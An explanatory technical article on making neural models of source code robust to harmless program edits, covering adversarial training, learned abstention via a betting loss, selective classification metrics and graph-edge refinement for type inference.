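# Robust training with learned abstention for models of source code

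## Code models, harmless edits and the option to abstain

A code model is a neural network that takes a program as input and predicts a property of it, or writes code. Some code models find bugs, describe in English what a function does, or detect malicious software. Type inference, among the best-studied tasks, means predicting a variable's data type, such as string or number, from the rest of the code. Programs in JavaScript and Python need not declare these types. According to *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024), Airbnb, Dropbox and Slack are among the firms that spent several years adding types by hand to codebases of millions of lines. Hand-written analysers can only approximate the solution, because the exact problem is usually undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it for every program.

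Neural models are accurate on code as programmers wrote it, but much less reliable once someone edits it, even when the edit doesn't change the correct answer. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) proposed training the model to be right under such edits on the inputs it can handle, and to abstain (return no prediction) on the rest.

### Twelve predictions in one snippet

Their running example is a few lines of JavaScript that extract the red component of a colour:

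```
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
  red = v >> 16;
}
```

Given the text "#ff8800" and the base 16, `hex.substring(1)` drops the leading "#", `parseInt` reads the rest as a base-16 number, and the shift `>> 16` keeps the part of that number that encodes red. The snippet has twelve positions that need a type. Both occurrences of `hex` and the result of the `substring` call are strings, and the other nine are numbers. Each input x is a program together with one position in it, the label y is the true type at that position, and the network f returns a probability for every type. The most probable type is the prediction.

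Renaming `hex` to `color` throughout changes neither what the program does nor any of the twelve true types. In Bielik and Vechev's illustration, however, the model now labels the parameter `color` a number and the `substring` call a boolean. It still labels `v` and the `parseInt` call correctly, but with much less confidence.

A variable's name is usually good evidence of its type. A network trained on thousands of programs in which `hex` held text will rely on the name, and may rely on it more than on the operations the program performs. Lucchetti and Guha give a simple example of such a shortcut, the assumption that a variable named `n` must be an integer.

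Large language models have since overtaken the small specialised networks at type prediction, but they have the same fault. Lucchetti and Guha took real source files in which StarCoderBase, an open code model, predicted a type correctly, then applied behaviour-preserving edits one after another until the prediction went wrong. In one Python file, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change the prediction from the correct type, `dict`, to `Repository`, a made-up type. They kept only the programs on which some run of edits succeeded, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. In the smaller of their two models, adding a correction vector to the network's internal activations restored the right type in 90% of the held-out Python cases where renamed types had caused the error. This suggests that the model could still infer the type but the edit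 had kept it from using that ability.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured the effect of harmless edits on a related task, predicting the output of short Python programs. When they replaced the programs' identifiers with common but irrelevant names from popular projects, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 99.24% to about 76.4%. It fell about as far when they restructured the code instead, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started from the same accuracy and dropped only to 98.37% under renaming and 95.79% under restructuring, so a large model need not be this fragile. However, *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) still reports that models' conclusions about code can shift when only the identifiers change.

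### Edits that keep the right answer

Renaming `hex` is a semantics-preserving edit, meaning that it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. For type inference, only the correct prediction has to stay the same, so Bielik and Vechev work with label-preserving edits, which may change what the program does. For example, *Robust Models for Source Code* (Bielik, 2020) replaces the constant 1 with 42 in these same lines. The function then discards 42 characters and can no longer read colours, but the correct types are unchanged because 42 is still a number and the `substring` call still returns a string.

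| Kind of edit | Applied to the snippet | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `hex` becomes `color` | None |
| Constant substitution | `substring(1)` becomes `substring(42)` | Drops 42 characters instead of one |
| Added argument | `substring(1)` becomes `substring(1, 3)` | Keeps only two characters |
| Dead code | Insert `if (false) { t = 0; }` | None, since the line never runs |

Bielik and Vechev define a semantics-preserving edit as one that keeps both the program's behaviour and the label. Every such edit is therefore label-preserving, but some label-preserving edits, such as swapping 1 for 42, change the behaviour. The definition mentions the label because an edit can keep the behaviour and still change the right answer. For example, renaming a variable could do this if the task were to suggest a good name for it. Which edits are harmless depends on the task. Substituting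 constants is fair when predicting types but unfair when predicting a program's output, which usually depends on them.

Some harmless edits reduce a model's accuracy far more than others. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) studied models that predict a function's name from its body. One model, code2seq, correctly predicted the name `indexOfTarget` for a Java method, but predicted `search` after they added statements that print log messages. Over a whole test set, code2seq scored 41.4 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Inserting a single print statement, with its text chosen to do the most harm, lowered the score by 10.2 points. Renaming one local variable lowered it by 2.5 points, and unrolling a `while` loop by only 0.4. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the strength of the most damaging attacks to the new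 words they add to the program.

### Answering only above a threshold

A model that can abstain needs a rule for when to answer. A selective model adds to the predictor f a selection function g, which gives every input a score, and a threshold h:

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) ≥ h, and "abstain" otherwise.

In Bielik and Vechev's system, the score lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns it with a loss function that penalizes abstaining less than a bad guess. With h = 0.9, their model correctly predicts the types at five of the twelve positions in the original snippet: the assigned variable `v`, the `parseInt` call, the `substring` call and the constants 1 and 16. It abstains on the other seven, including the two parameters, because it is too uncertain of their types.

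Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a model by two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs alone. If a(x) equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains, and E denotes the average over inputs, then

coverage = E[a(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · a(x)] / E[a(x)]

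where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a model answers all 100 inputs and gets 12 wrong. Raising h to 0.7 removes 20 answers, 8 of them wrong, so coverage falls to 80% and the error rate to 4 in 80, or 5%. Raising h to 0.9 removes 30 more answers, 3 of them wrong, so coverage falls to 50% and the error rate to 1 in 50, or 2%. The number of correct answers also falls, from 88 to 76 to 49.

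Real models trade in much the same way. Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image classifier with an error rate of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and chose thresholds to meet a series of error targets. Getting the error down to 4.86% meant abstaining on 4% of the test images. Getting it down to 0.92% meant abstaining on 21%. (Some authors, Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, among them, let a high score stand for uncertainty, so that the model answers when the score is below the threshold. The idea is the same.)

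Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees the error rate with high probability, but only for new inputs from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold. Editing programs to find failures breaks that assumption, as the renamed snippet shows. After `hex` becomes `color`, the wrong types for the parameter and the `substring` call both score 0.9, enough to pass the threshold. The correct answers for `parseInt` and `v` drop from 1.0 to 0.6 and 0.4, so the model withholds them. The model gave five answers before the edit, all correct, and gives four after it, two of them wrong. One of the wrong answers is for the parameter, where the model had sensibly abstained before the edit. A threshold is therefore not enough to protect the model unless the scores also hold up under edits.

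### Training on the worst edit

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples as they stand. Adversarial training first replaces each example with its worst edited version. With N examples, the objective is to choose the network's parameters so as to minimise

(1/N) · Σ max ℓ((f, g)(x + δ), y), with the maximum over all δ ⊆ Δ(x).

Here Δ(x) is the set of edits allowed for the input x, δ is a sequence of edits from that set, and x + δ is the program after them. The loss ℓ is now a smooth penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to acceptable outputs. For the snippet, the inner maximisation might replace `hex` with `color`, `i` and `tmp` in turn, compute the loss for each, and pass the version with the highest loss to the training step.

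Adversarial training comes from work on images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulated it as two nested problems: an inner maximisation finds the attack that most increases the model's loss, and an outer minimisation trains the model to reduce that loss. The attacks could change every pixel, but only by a small amount. This approach is harder to apply to code. There are no intermediate values between names such as `hex` and `color`, so an attack cannot move towards a failure in small steps as it can with pixel values. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that a person can see any edit to code, however small. The attacker therefore has to be limited to edits that preserve the program's meaning.

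The number of candidates is another difficulty. If names come from a vocabulary of V, a function with n arguments has roughly Vⁿ possible renamings. With 10,000 names, the snippet's two parameters alone give about a hundred million. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard, whereas the corresponding problem for images is NP-complete and so probably easier. Their proof allows extremely long sequences, so it is weak evidence about attacks that use only a few edits, and the number of renamings is the more practical obstacle.

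The problem is worse in long programs. Many run to hundreds of lines and the usual networks read all of them, so an edit anywhere can change any prediction. Renaming a variable also requires changing every use of it at once to keep the program valid. In the snippet, that one renaming changed the predictions at four positions.

In practice, researchers settle for a bad edit instead of the worst one. Bielik and Vechev sample at random: for each example they draw a rate, apply edits at that rate across the positions in the program, and explore 20 variants in training. One pass of renamings and constant substitutions over their whole training set takes 0.1 seconds, but a pass of structural edits takes 7 seconds because the software must rebuild each program and convert it back. Ramakrishnan and colleagues search harder by inserting or renaming code with a blank where the new word should go, then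 using the network's gradients to pick the word that raises the loss most. Any claim that a model is robust therefore applies only to the edits tried, and a stronger search may find more failures.

Adversarial training helps code models. On one Java dataset, a standard network for naming functions had an F1 score of 37.8 on unedited programs and 23.3 under attack. The version that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained adversarially scored 40.7 and 32.0, so it still lost almost nine points to edits that don't change what the program does.

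Both of those networks had to answer every time. Bielik and Vechev, whose ordinary type-inference models failed under some edit on about half of all inputs, argue that this requirement is part of the problem. Some types are ambiguous from the code at hand, and a model that must name one anyway will guess from whatever cues are available. Learning to abstain in these cases is easier than learning the correct label. Their method therefore splits the inputs into two groups. Where the model answers, it must be right under every allowed edit. For example, it must label the `substring` call a string whether the variable is named `hex`, `color` or `tmp`. On the other inputs, it only has to keep abstaining under those edits. It may never predict that the parameter `radix` is a number, as long as no edit makes it answer "boolean".

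## Training a network to abstain with a betting loss

To split the inputs this way, Bielik and Vechev needed a loss under which abstaining costs more than a right answer but less than a wrong one. They took it from image classification, where Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, had treated each prediction as a bet. The network gets one extra output, "abstain", beside its m ordinary labels, and the m + 1 outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. If y is the true label, the loss is

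loss = −log(o · p_y + p_abstain)

where p_y is the probability on the true label, p_abstain is the probability on the extra output, and o is the payoff for a correct bet. The rest of the network stays as it was.

### A horse race with money held back

A gambler arrives at a race with one unit of money and divides it among m horses. The winner pays o times the stake placed on it, and the other horses pay nothing. The gambler may also keep some of the money. If horse y wins, the gambler leaves with

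o · (stake on y) + (money kept).

Suppose the gambler carries all of this money from race to race. Each race multiplies it by such a factor, so it grows fastest in the long run if the gambler maximises the average logarithm of the factor. This also rules out staking everything on a bet that could lose, because a single loss would leave the gambler with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

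For a classifier, each input is a race, each label is a horse, and p_abstain is the money kept. Maximising the average logarithm is then the same as minimising the loss above. With o = 1 and no option to keep money, the loss becomes −log p_y, which is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

Bielik and Vechev's type-inference task has nine labels: four basic types, four function types and one label for everything else. Suppose that at some position in a program, given all the network can see, the type is "number" with probability 0.9, and the other 0.1 is spread evenly over the remaining eight labels. If the gambler stakes b on "number" and keeps 1 − b, the average logarithm is

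0.9 · log(1 + (o − 1) · b) + 0.1 · log(1 − b).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stake:

b = (0.9 · o − 1) / (o − 1).

At o = 2 the best stake is 0.8, so the ideal network puts 0.8 on "number" and 0.2 on "abstain". At o = 1.2 the stake drops to 0.4. Below o = 1.11 or so the formula turns negative, which means that the best choice is to keep everything. (Small side bets on the other eight labels don't help at any payoff below 9.)

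If the probability is p instead of 0.9, the stake is positive only if p is greater than 1/o. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves this rule for two labels. The rule closely resembles an older one, which Rabanser traces to a 1957 paper by Chow. Chow's rule gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty c for abstaining. The average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so answering is better when p is greater than 1 − c. The two rules have the same threshold when c = 1 − 1/o. The penalty for abstaining is therefore half the penalty for an error at o = 2, a sixth of it at o = 1.2, and zero at o = 1.

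Ziyin and colleagues prove that the payoff o is useful only between 1 and m. If o is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than the gambler staked, so the best strategy is never to bet. If o is above m, the gambler can split the money evenly among all m horses and be certain of leaving with o/m units, which is more than 1, so there is no reason to hold any back.

Even within this range, a high payoff can keep the network from abstaining when the answer is uncertain. Suppose "string" and "number" each have probability 0.5 and no other type is possible. At any payoff above 2, the best bet puts half the money on each type and holds none back, because the gambler profits whichever is correct. The ideal network would then give "abstain" a probability of zero, even though the two types are equally likely. Below 2, the best choice is to abstain completely, so a network that has to recognise two-way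 ambiguity needs a low payoff by the end of training.

### Lowering the payoff during training

If the payoff o is too low, a network can learn early in training to abstain on every input. Ziyin and colleagues kept o fixed, and their networks ended up abstaining on every CIFAR-10 image whenever o was below 6.3. An untrained network can do no better than give each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, and 0.1 · o is less than 1 for every payoff below 10, so abstaining is the better bet at that stage. It would be a poor strategy for a trained network, since most of the images are easy to recognise. But once p_abstain gets close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes and the network stops learning from that example. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar collapse in reinforcement learning.

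Ziyin and colleagues avoided the collapse by training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes over the training data) and then switching to the betting loss. The stalled learning can be useful if the labels are unreliable. In *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, a network trained on handwritten digits with 80% of the labels corrupted reached 76% test accuracy with the betting loss. With cross-entropy, the network memorised the false labels and reached 19%.

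Bielik and Vechev lower the payoff o gradually during training. They start with o equal to the number of labels, which is nine in their task. At that payoff, abstaining gives the same return as spreading the probability evenly over all nine types, so an untrained network gains nothing by abstaining. After some epochs, they begin to reduce o step by step. If they want 100% accuracy on the answered inputs, they reduce it to 1 and train at that value until the network converges. For a lower target, they stop at 1 + ε, and they find ε by reducing the payoff until just before the model would abstain on every input.

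The selection function is g(x) = 1 − p_abstain, the total probability the model assigns to real types. If the model answers, it rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and returns the most likely type. For example, an output of 0.54 for "number", 0.06 for "string" and 0.40 for "abstain" gives g(x) = 0.6. At a threshold of h = 0.5 the model answers "number", with a rescaled probability of 0.9, and at h = 0.9 it abstains. Bielik and Vechev set the threshold after training, at the level where the answers reach the required accuracy, so they can trade coverage for accuracy without retraining.

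### Why a payoff of 1 does not reward coverage

At o = 1 the loss depends only on the total probability on wrong labels, p_wrong:

loss = −log(p_y + p_abstain) = −log(1 − p_wrong).

The table gives the loss for four possible outputs. Lower is better, and a negative loss corresponds to a profit at the races.

| Correct label | Abstain | Wrong labels | Loss at o = 2 | Loss at o = 1.2 | Loss at o = 1 |
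|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.59 | −0.08 | 0.11 |

With a payoff of 2 or 1.2, a confident correct answer gives a lower loss than abstaining. With a payoff of 1, the loss is the same for both and for any mixture of them. If the label is at all uncertain, abstaining is then strictly better, because a bet can lose money but cannot make a profit. A model that abstains on every input therefore minimises the loss. Bielik and Vechev acknowledge this and note that such a model would be useless in practice.

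The number of inputs the final model answers must then depend on the course of training. When the payoff o is 1, each gradient step raises the network's raw scores for the correct label and for "abstain" in proportion to their current probabilities. If the correct label has probability 0.6 and "abstain" has 0.1, the correct label's score rises six times as much. If the probabilities are swapped, the score for "abstain" rises six times as much. The network will therefore tend to keep answering inputs it could already answer when the payoff reached 1, and keep abstaining on those where it was abstaining. This calculation treats each input separately, but in a real network all inputs share the same weights, so training on ambiguous inputs can also push clear ones towards abstention. The length of the high-payoff phase and the speed at which the payoff is lowered therefore affect coverage, although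 neither appears in the loss.

Bielik and Vechev discuss this weakness only for the ordinary loss, but it follows from the formula that the adversarial version shares it. For an input x with allowed edits Δ(x), the worst-case loss is

max over δ ⊆ Δ(x) of −log(o · p_y(x + δ) + p_abstain(x + δ)).

When o = 1, the loss is never negative, and a network that always abstains has a loss of exactly 0 under every edit, however strong the search for harmful edits is. The loss also doesn't penalise a network that answers correctly on the original program and abstains on edited versions, because both outputs have a loss of 0.

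A payoff above 1 does reward answering, but only under a strict condition. Rearranging the formula shows that an answer beats complete abstention only if

p_wrong < (o − 1) · p_y

under the worst edit. At o = 1.1, for instance, the wrong labels together must stay below a tenth of the correct label's probability, whatever the attacker does to the program. An input that fails this test under a single edit is one on which the network would do better to abstain. So adversarial training adds to the pressure towards low coverage that a low payoff already creates.

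### Simpler scores and later comparisons

The obvious alternative is to train an ordinary classifier and use its highest softmax probability as the score, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did in 2017. In theory the betting loss should add little to this. In the nine-label example the best stake rises steadily with p, so ranking inputs by stake gives the same order as ranking them by probability. Ziyin and colleagues accept that one can calculate the ideal abstain score from the predicted probabilities without training a network for it. They argue that the betting loss helps because the network learns a better internal representation of the data. Their evidence is mostly visual. In two-dimensional plots of a digit classifier's internal activations, the digits form more clearly separated clusters after training with the betting loss.

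SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, deals with coverage directly. It has a separate output for the selection score and trains for a chosen coverage c. Its main loss is

selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty for answering too rarely. If the target is 70%, a network that always abstains pays 0.49 · λ, so abstaining on everything is no longer free. Another output has to label every training example, which keeps the network learning from the inputs it rejects. The drawback is that a new coverage target requires a new round of training. SelectiveNet also suits a different goal from Bielik and Vechev's, since it fixes the coverage and minimises the error, while they fix the accuracy and accept whatever coverage results.

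In 2019, Ziyin and colleagues reported that the betting loss gave an error rate of 0.66% on the answered CIFAR-10 images at 80% coverage, compared with 0.86% for SelectiveNet and 1.05% for the highest softmax probability. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet did better, with 0.32% against 0.43%. Ziyin and colleagues copied the rival figures from the SelectiveNet paper, and their own network was already more accurate when it answered every image (6.12% error against 6.79%). Some of its lead at 80% coverage therefore came from better predictions rather than better choices about when to abstain.

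Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*. They trained networks with each method, then ranked the test images twice, once by the method's own score and once by the highest softmax probability. The table shows the error rate, in percent, on the half of the images that the networks answered.

| Images | Deep Gamblers, abstain score | Deep Gamblers, softmax score | SelectiveNet, own score | SelectiveNet, softmax score |
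|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 13.54 | 4.40 | 10.38 | 4.18 |
| ImageNet-100 | 18.85 | 6.17 | 5.51 | 4.51 |
| Stanford Cars | 21.76 | 14.42 | 15.53 | 15.43 |

On ImageNet-100, the Deep Gamblers network had an error rate of 20.78% when it answered everything. Using the abstain output to withhold half of its answers lowered the error by less than two points, so the output was barely better than chance at identifying mistakes. Using the softmax score instead cut the error by more than two thirds. Based on the training curves, Mishra and colleagues attribute the weak abstain scores to overfitting. The loss did seem to help the network learn, since the same architecture with ordinary training had a full-coverage error of 21.80%. These results fit the claim about better representations, but they also suggest that the abstain output is the wrong part of the network to use as a score.

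Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a milder conclusion after comparing 22 scores on networks trained in several ways, including with the betting loss. Simple functions of the output probabilities and learned confidence outputs both performed best at detecting misclassified images of the kind seen in training. A learned score can therefore work, but it has no clear advantage over one that needs no special training.

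One possible weakness is that the payoff is the same for every example. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) points out that this gives the training no explicit way to direct abstention towards harder inputs. A later method, self-adaptive training, also has an abstain output but keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training example. It trains the abstain output on the examples that stay uncertain. Self-adaptive training still left room for improvement on Stanford Cars in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), where only an ensemble of five ordinary networks ranked its own errors consistently well.

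Bielik and Vechev use the score that did badly in the 2026 comparison, 1 − p_abstain. It may hurt their results less, because they have nine labels instead of a hundred or more and they lower the payoff during training. They don't report testing the softmax score on types, although they could compute it from their network's rescaled probabilities without retraining.

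## Learning which parts of a program the model may use

Abstaining lets the model skip hard inputs, but the network still reads the whole program, so an edit anywhere can cause a wrong prediction. Bielik and Vechev argue that adversarial training can't overcome this by itself, so they also restrict what the network reads. In the running example, the call returns a number whatever its arguments contain, so the model could safely base its prediction on `parseInt(_, _)`, which stands for any two-argument call to `parseInt`. Their method, representation refinement, discards the rest by representing the program as a graph and learning which edges to keep.

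### Programs as graphs

A compiler first turns code into a syntax tree, in which every construct is a node and its parts are the nodes below it. In the tree for the snippet, `hex` is below `hex.substring`, which is below `hex.substring(1)`, which is below the `parseInt` call. Each node has a category, such as "identifier" or "call", and may also have a value, such as `hex` or `1`.

Bielik and Vechev turn this tree into a program graph with three kinds of edges. Syntax edges are the links already in the tree. Last-usage edges join successive uses of the same variable, so the `v` that receives the result of `parseInt` is one step away from the `v` in `v >> 16`. Returns-to edges join each return statement to its function.

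The design follows *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017), which represented programs as graphs to bring distant but related parts closer together. The graphs had ten relations, including one from each word to the next and one from an assigned variable to the variables in the expression assigned to it. Every edge also had a matching edge in the opposite direction. The average graph had 2,228 nodes and 8,350 edges. The model found a real bug in RavenDB, an open-source database, where a programmer had written the variable `clazz` instead of `first`. Bielik and Vechev start with fewer relations and then remove edges.

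A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, its state, which at first represents only the node's own content. The network then updates all the states together, in steps. In Allamanis and colleagues' version, the update for a node v is

m = Σ f_k(h_u), summed over every edge of relation k that runs from some node u to v

new h_v = GRU(m, h_v)

Here h_u and h_v are the current states, f_k is a linear function that the network learns for relation k, and GRU is a small learned unit that merges the incoming message m with the old state. The experiments used eight steps. Fewer steps gave poor results, and more hardly helped.

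After one step a node's state reflects its neighbours, and after k steps it can reflect any node up to k edges away. Information about the name `hex` therefore reaches the `parseInt` call at the third step (later with a real parser, which adds a few nodes in between). If no path of edges leads from `hex` to the call, the name can't influence the prediction there, whatever weights the network has learned. A recurrent network processes the program word by word, so it has no edges to remove.

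Bielik and Vechev also have the model learn how many steps to use for each node, and half of the nodes use fewer than three. This already keeps many predictions local, but a prediction can still depend on anything within those few steps, even if it is irrelevant.

### Keeping the fewest kinds of edge

A refinement α takes a program graph and returns the same nodes with only some of the edges. Bielik and Vechev want the smallest graphs on which the model does as well as before:

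minimise Σ |α(x)|

subject to Σ ℓ(f(α(x)), y) ≈ Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

where |α(x)| is the number of edges left in the graph of input x, ℓ is the betting loss, and the sums run over the training examples. The option to abstain matters here, because holding the loss constant for a model that had to guess on the hard inputs would mean keeping most of the edges. The sums also include the inputs on which the model abstains, because it has to go on abstaining once the edges are gone.

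Bielik and Vechev choose which edges to keep using only three facts about each edge: its relation, the category of the node where it starts, and the category of the node where it ends. Together these define a kind of edge, for example "syntax edge from an identifier to a call". The refinement is a list of kinds to keep, and the same list applies to every program. A second network that read the whole program might choose edges well, but any edit could then change its choice, and the prediction would again depend on the whole program.

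The choice of which edges to keep does not depend on names or constants. Bielik and Vechev describe this as regularisation, which guards against fitting the training data too closely. It also guarantees that renaming a variable or changing a constant never changes which edges survive. If no surviving path leads from `hex` to the `parseInt` call, renaming `hex` cannot change the prediction there. This guarantee does not cover structural edits. Replacing `1` with a conditional expression that always yields 1 puts a new node between the constant and the call, so two edges of other kinds replace the original one. The edit may cut a path that the model relied on, or open one that was closed.

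Judging edges by kind is also crude. In a plain syntax tree, `parseInt` and `radix` are both identifiers directly below the same call, so a list that allows the function's name would also allow the argument's name. The parser in Bielik and Vechev's published code groups items in brackets under a separate list node, which puts the two names on different kinds of edge. Which edges the refinement can separate therefore depends on how the parser builds its trees.

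Refinement also cannot stop the model from using the node at which it makes a prediction. When the model predicts the type of the parameter `hex`, the name is part of that node, so the model can use it even if every edge is removed. After the renaming to `color`, one of the model's two confident errors was at such a node. Only adversarial training and abstention can help in that case.

### Finding the relevant edges with a flow problem

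With 100 kinds of edge there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, too many to test one by one. Bielik and Vechev instead estimate which nodes matter to each prediction, then look for the lowest-cost kinds of edge that connect those nodes to the prediction.

The estimate comes from gradients. For each node v they take the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's embedding e_v (the numbers that represent its content), add up the absolute values, and divide by the total for all nodes:

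a_v = ‖∂ℓ/∂e_v‖₁ / Σ_u ‖∂ℓ/∂e_u‖₁

The scores for one prediction add up to 1. A high score means that a small change to the node's content would change the loss a lot. Nodes that score above a chosen cutoff count as relevant.

To find the edges, one can picture relevance as water. Every relevant node is a source that supplies 100 · a_v units, rounded down, and the node where the model makes its prediction is a sink that takes in all of it. Water moves only along edges. Each kind of edge q has a capacity c_q, the most that any single edge of that kind may carry, and capacity costs money. The problem is then to

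minimise Σ c_q

subject to two conditions: the flow on each edge is at most the capacity of its kind, and at each node

supply + inflow = outflow.

The supply is positive at a source, negative at the sink and zero everywhere else. Because the quantities are whole numbers and the conditions are linear, the problem is an integer linear program, for which efficient solvers exist. The refinement keeps every kind of edge whose capacity in the solution is above zero.

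Bielik and Vechev give an example of a six-node graph in which every edge is a syntax edge and the prediction is made at node 1. Nodes 1 and 2 have category A, nodes 3 and 5 have category B, and node 6 has category D. Node 1 is connected to nodes 2 and 3, node 2 to node 5, and node 3 to node 6. The gradient scores are 0.3 for node 1 and 0.7 for node 6. Node 1 needs no edge to reach itself, so its score is ignored, and node 6 is the only source, with 70 units.

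| Node | Supply | Inflow | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | −70 | 70 | 0 |

The water flows from 6 to 3 along an edge of kind D→B, then from 3 to 1 along an edge of kind B→A. Those two kinds need a capacity of 70 each. The other five kinds in the graph get zero, for a total cost of 140. The refined graph has three edges left:

```
6 (D) → 3 (B) → 1 (A)        5 (B) → 2 (A)
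```

The edge from 5 to 2 carries no flow. The refinement keeps it because it is the same kind as the edge from 3 to 1, and edges of the same kind can't be separated. It does no harm here, since no edge leads from node 2 to node 1. The link between nodes 1 and 3 now runs only from 3 to 1, which is possible because A→B and B→A count as separate kinds.

A surviving edge like this can matter when there is more than one program. The solver handles all the training examples together, with a single capacity for each kind of edge. If another program needs an edge of kind A→A, the edge from 2 to 1 returns to this graph too, and an edit to node 5 can again affect the prediction at node 1. The more varied the predictions, the more edges the shared list has to keep, which is one reason why Bielik and Vechev train several models in turn, each with its own list.

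### The training loop

Training one robust model alternates between refinement and adversarial training. In outline, Bielik and Vechev's procedure is:

```
1  kept = all kinds of edge
2  train f and g to predict or abstain, on the full graphs
3  repeat:
4      new = the kinds of edge that the flow problem selects for f and g
5      if new is no smaller than kept: stop repeating
6      kept = new
7      delete all other edges from the training graphs
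8      continue training f and g, now adversarially, on the reduced graphs
9  set the threshold h so that the answers reach the target accuracy
```

Line 2 uses no harmful edits because it only gives a quick estimate of which inputs the model can answer with confidence. Lines 2 and 8 both use an accuracy goal slightly below the target because the right set of edges isn't known until the loop ends. Line 8 starts from the existing weights to save time.

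The two kinds of training should help each other. Once the model has trained on enough renamed variables, it should rely less on names, so the gradient scores of the nodes that hold them fall and the next refinement can remove the edges leading to those nodes. Fewer edits can then affect the prediction, which makes the next round of adversarial training easier. The loop must end because line 7 deletes edges permanently and each pass either removes another kind of edge or stops.

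Permanent deletion is also risky because the first refinement follows the gradients of a model that has never seen an edited program. If that model relies on a variable's name and ignores the operations on it, the name gets the high score, and the refinement may delete the edges leading to the operations. Adversarial training can later teach the model that the name is unreliable, but by then the graph lacks the better evidence, so the model can only abstain on an input it might otherwise have answered.

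The procedure is much slower than ordinary training. According to the notes on Bielik and Vechev's code, an ordinary recurrent network trains in about two minutes on one graphics card, while a chain of eight refined models takes several hours.

### Searching for harmful edits

The adversarial training in line 8 needs edits that make the model fail, and Bielik and Vechev describe three ways to find them. The simplest is random sampling. They draw the edit rate for each example from a normal distribution, N(0.1, 0.4), so that some variants have a few changes and others have many. (Taken literally, about 40% of the draws are negative, which would leave the program unedited.) Random sampling is fast and works for every type of edit, but it does not target the positions that matter.

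Gradients can guide the search. The search can choose positions in proportion to the same relevance scores that the refinement uses, plus a small constant so that no position is ruled out. It can also use gradients to choose the new content. Bielik illustrates this by replacing `hex` with a blend of 0.45 parts `color`, 0.20 parts `i` and 0.35 parts `tmp`, which is possible because the network represents each name as a list of numbers that can be averaged. The search then adjusts the proportions to raise the loss, but the final edit has to use a real name because a blend isn't a program. This works for names and constants but not for choosing a structural edit, such as a block of dead code, because a whole new piece of program has no single value to adjust. Gradients can still fill a blank within such a piece, as in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attacks.

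The remaining way is to shrink the search. An edit can affect a prediction only if a path of edges leads from the edited position to the predicted node, so the search can ignore all other positions. This rules out few positions on a full graph but may rule out nearly all of them after refinement. For example, if the model receives only `parseInt(_, _)`, there are no variable names left to try. The approach also works for structural edits and combines with random or gradient-guided sampling. Its drawback is that the dependencies must be easy to check, which Bielik and Vechev show only for graph networks.

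Their experiments combined random sampling with the smaller search space and left out gradient guidance. They also departed from the min-max formula by training on every variant that fooled the model, out of 20 per example, rather than only the one with the highest loss. They estimate that this enlarges the training set by up to two orders of magnitude, because the variants change from one epoch to the next.

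Random sampling was probably good enough early in training, when almost any edit causes errors. It seems less adequate once a model resists most edits, because failures are then rare and 20 random tries may find none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied models that name functions and found that, in every evaluation, training against an adversary that searches for damaging edits beat simply adding edited programs to the training data. A guided search over names might therefore have made Bielik and Vechev's models even more robust.

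Very small graphs don't need a search. The network has a finite vocabulary, so if only one variable name can reach a prediction, trying every name in the vocabulary proves whether any renaming can change the answer. With two or more names, there are again so many combinations that checking them all takes a lot of computation. Bielik and Vechev point out that complete checks like this are feasible for some predictions, but the robustness they report is based on sampled edits.

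### Limits of the flow problem

The solver finds the best solution to the flow problem, which differs from Bielik and Vechev's original goal of keeping as few edges as possible. The flow problem minimizes the sum of capacities, and each kind of edge counts once, however often it occurs. Carrying 70 units along a chain of ten edges of the same kind adds 70 to the sum, while a direct route over two edges of different kinds adds 140, so the best solution may use the longer route. The constraints also don't limit a route to the number of steps the network takes, so some relevant information might have a path to the prediction but never reach it.

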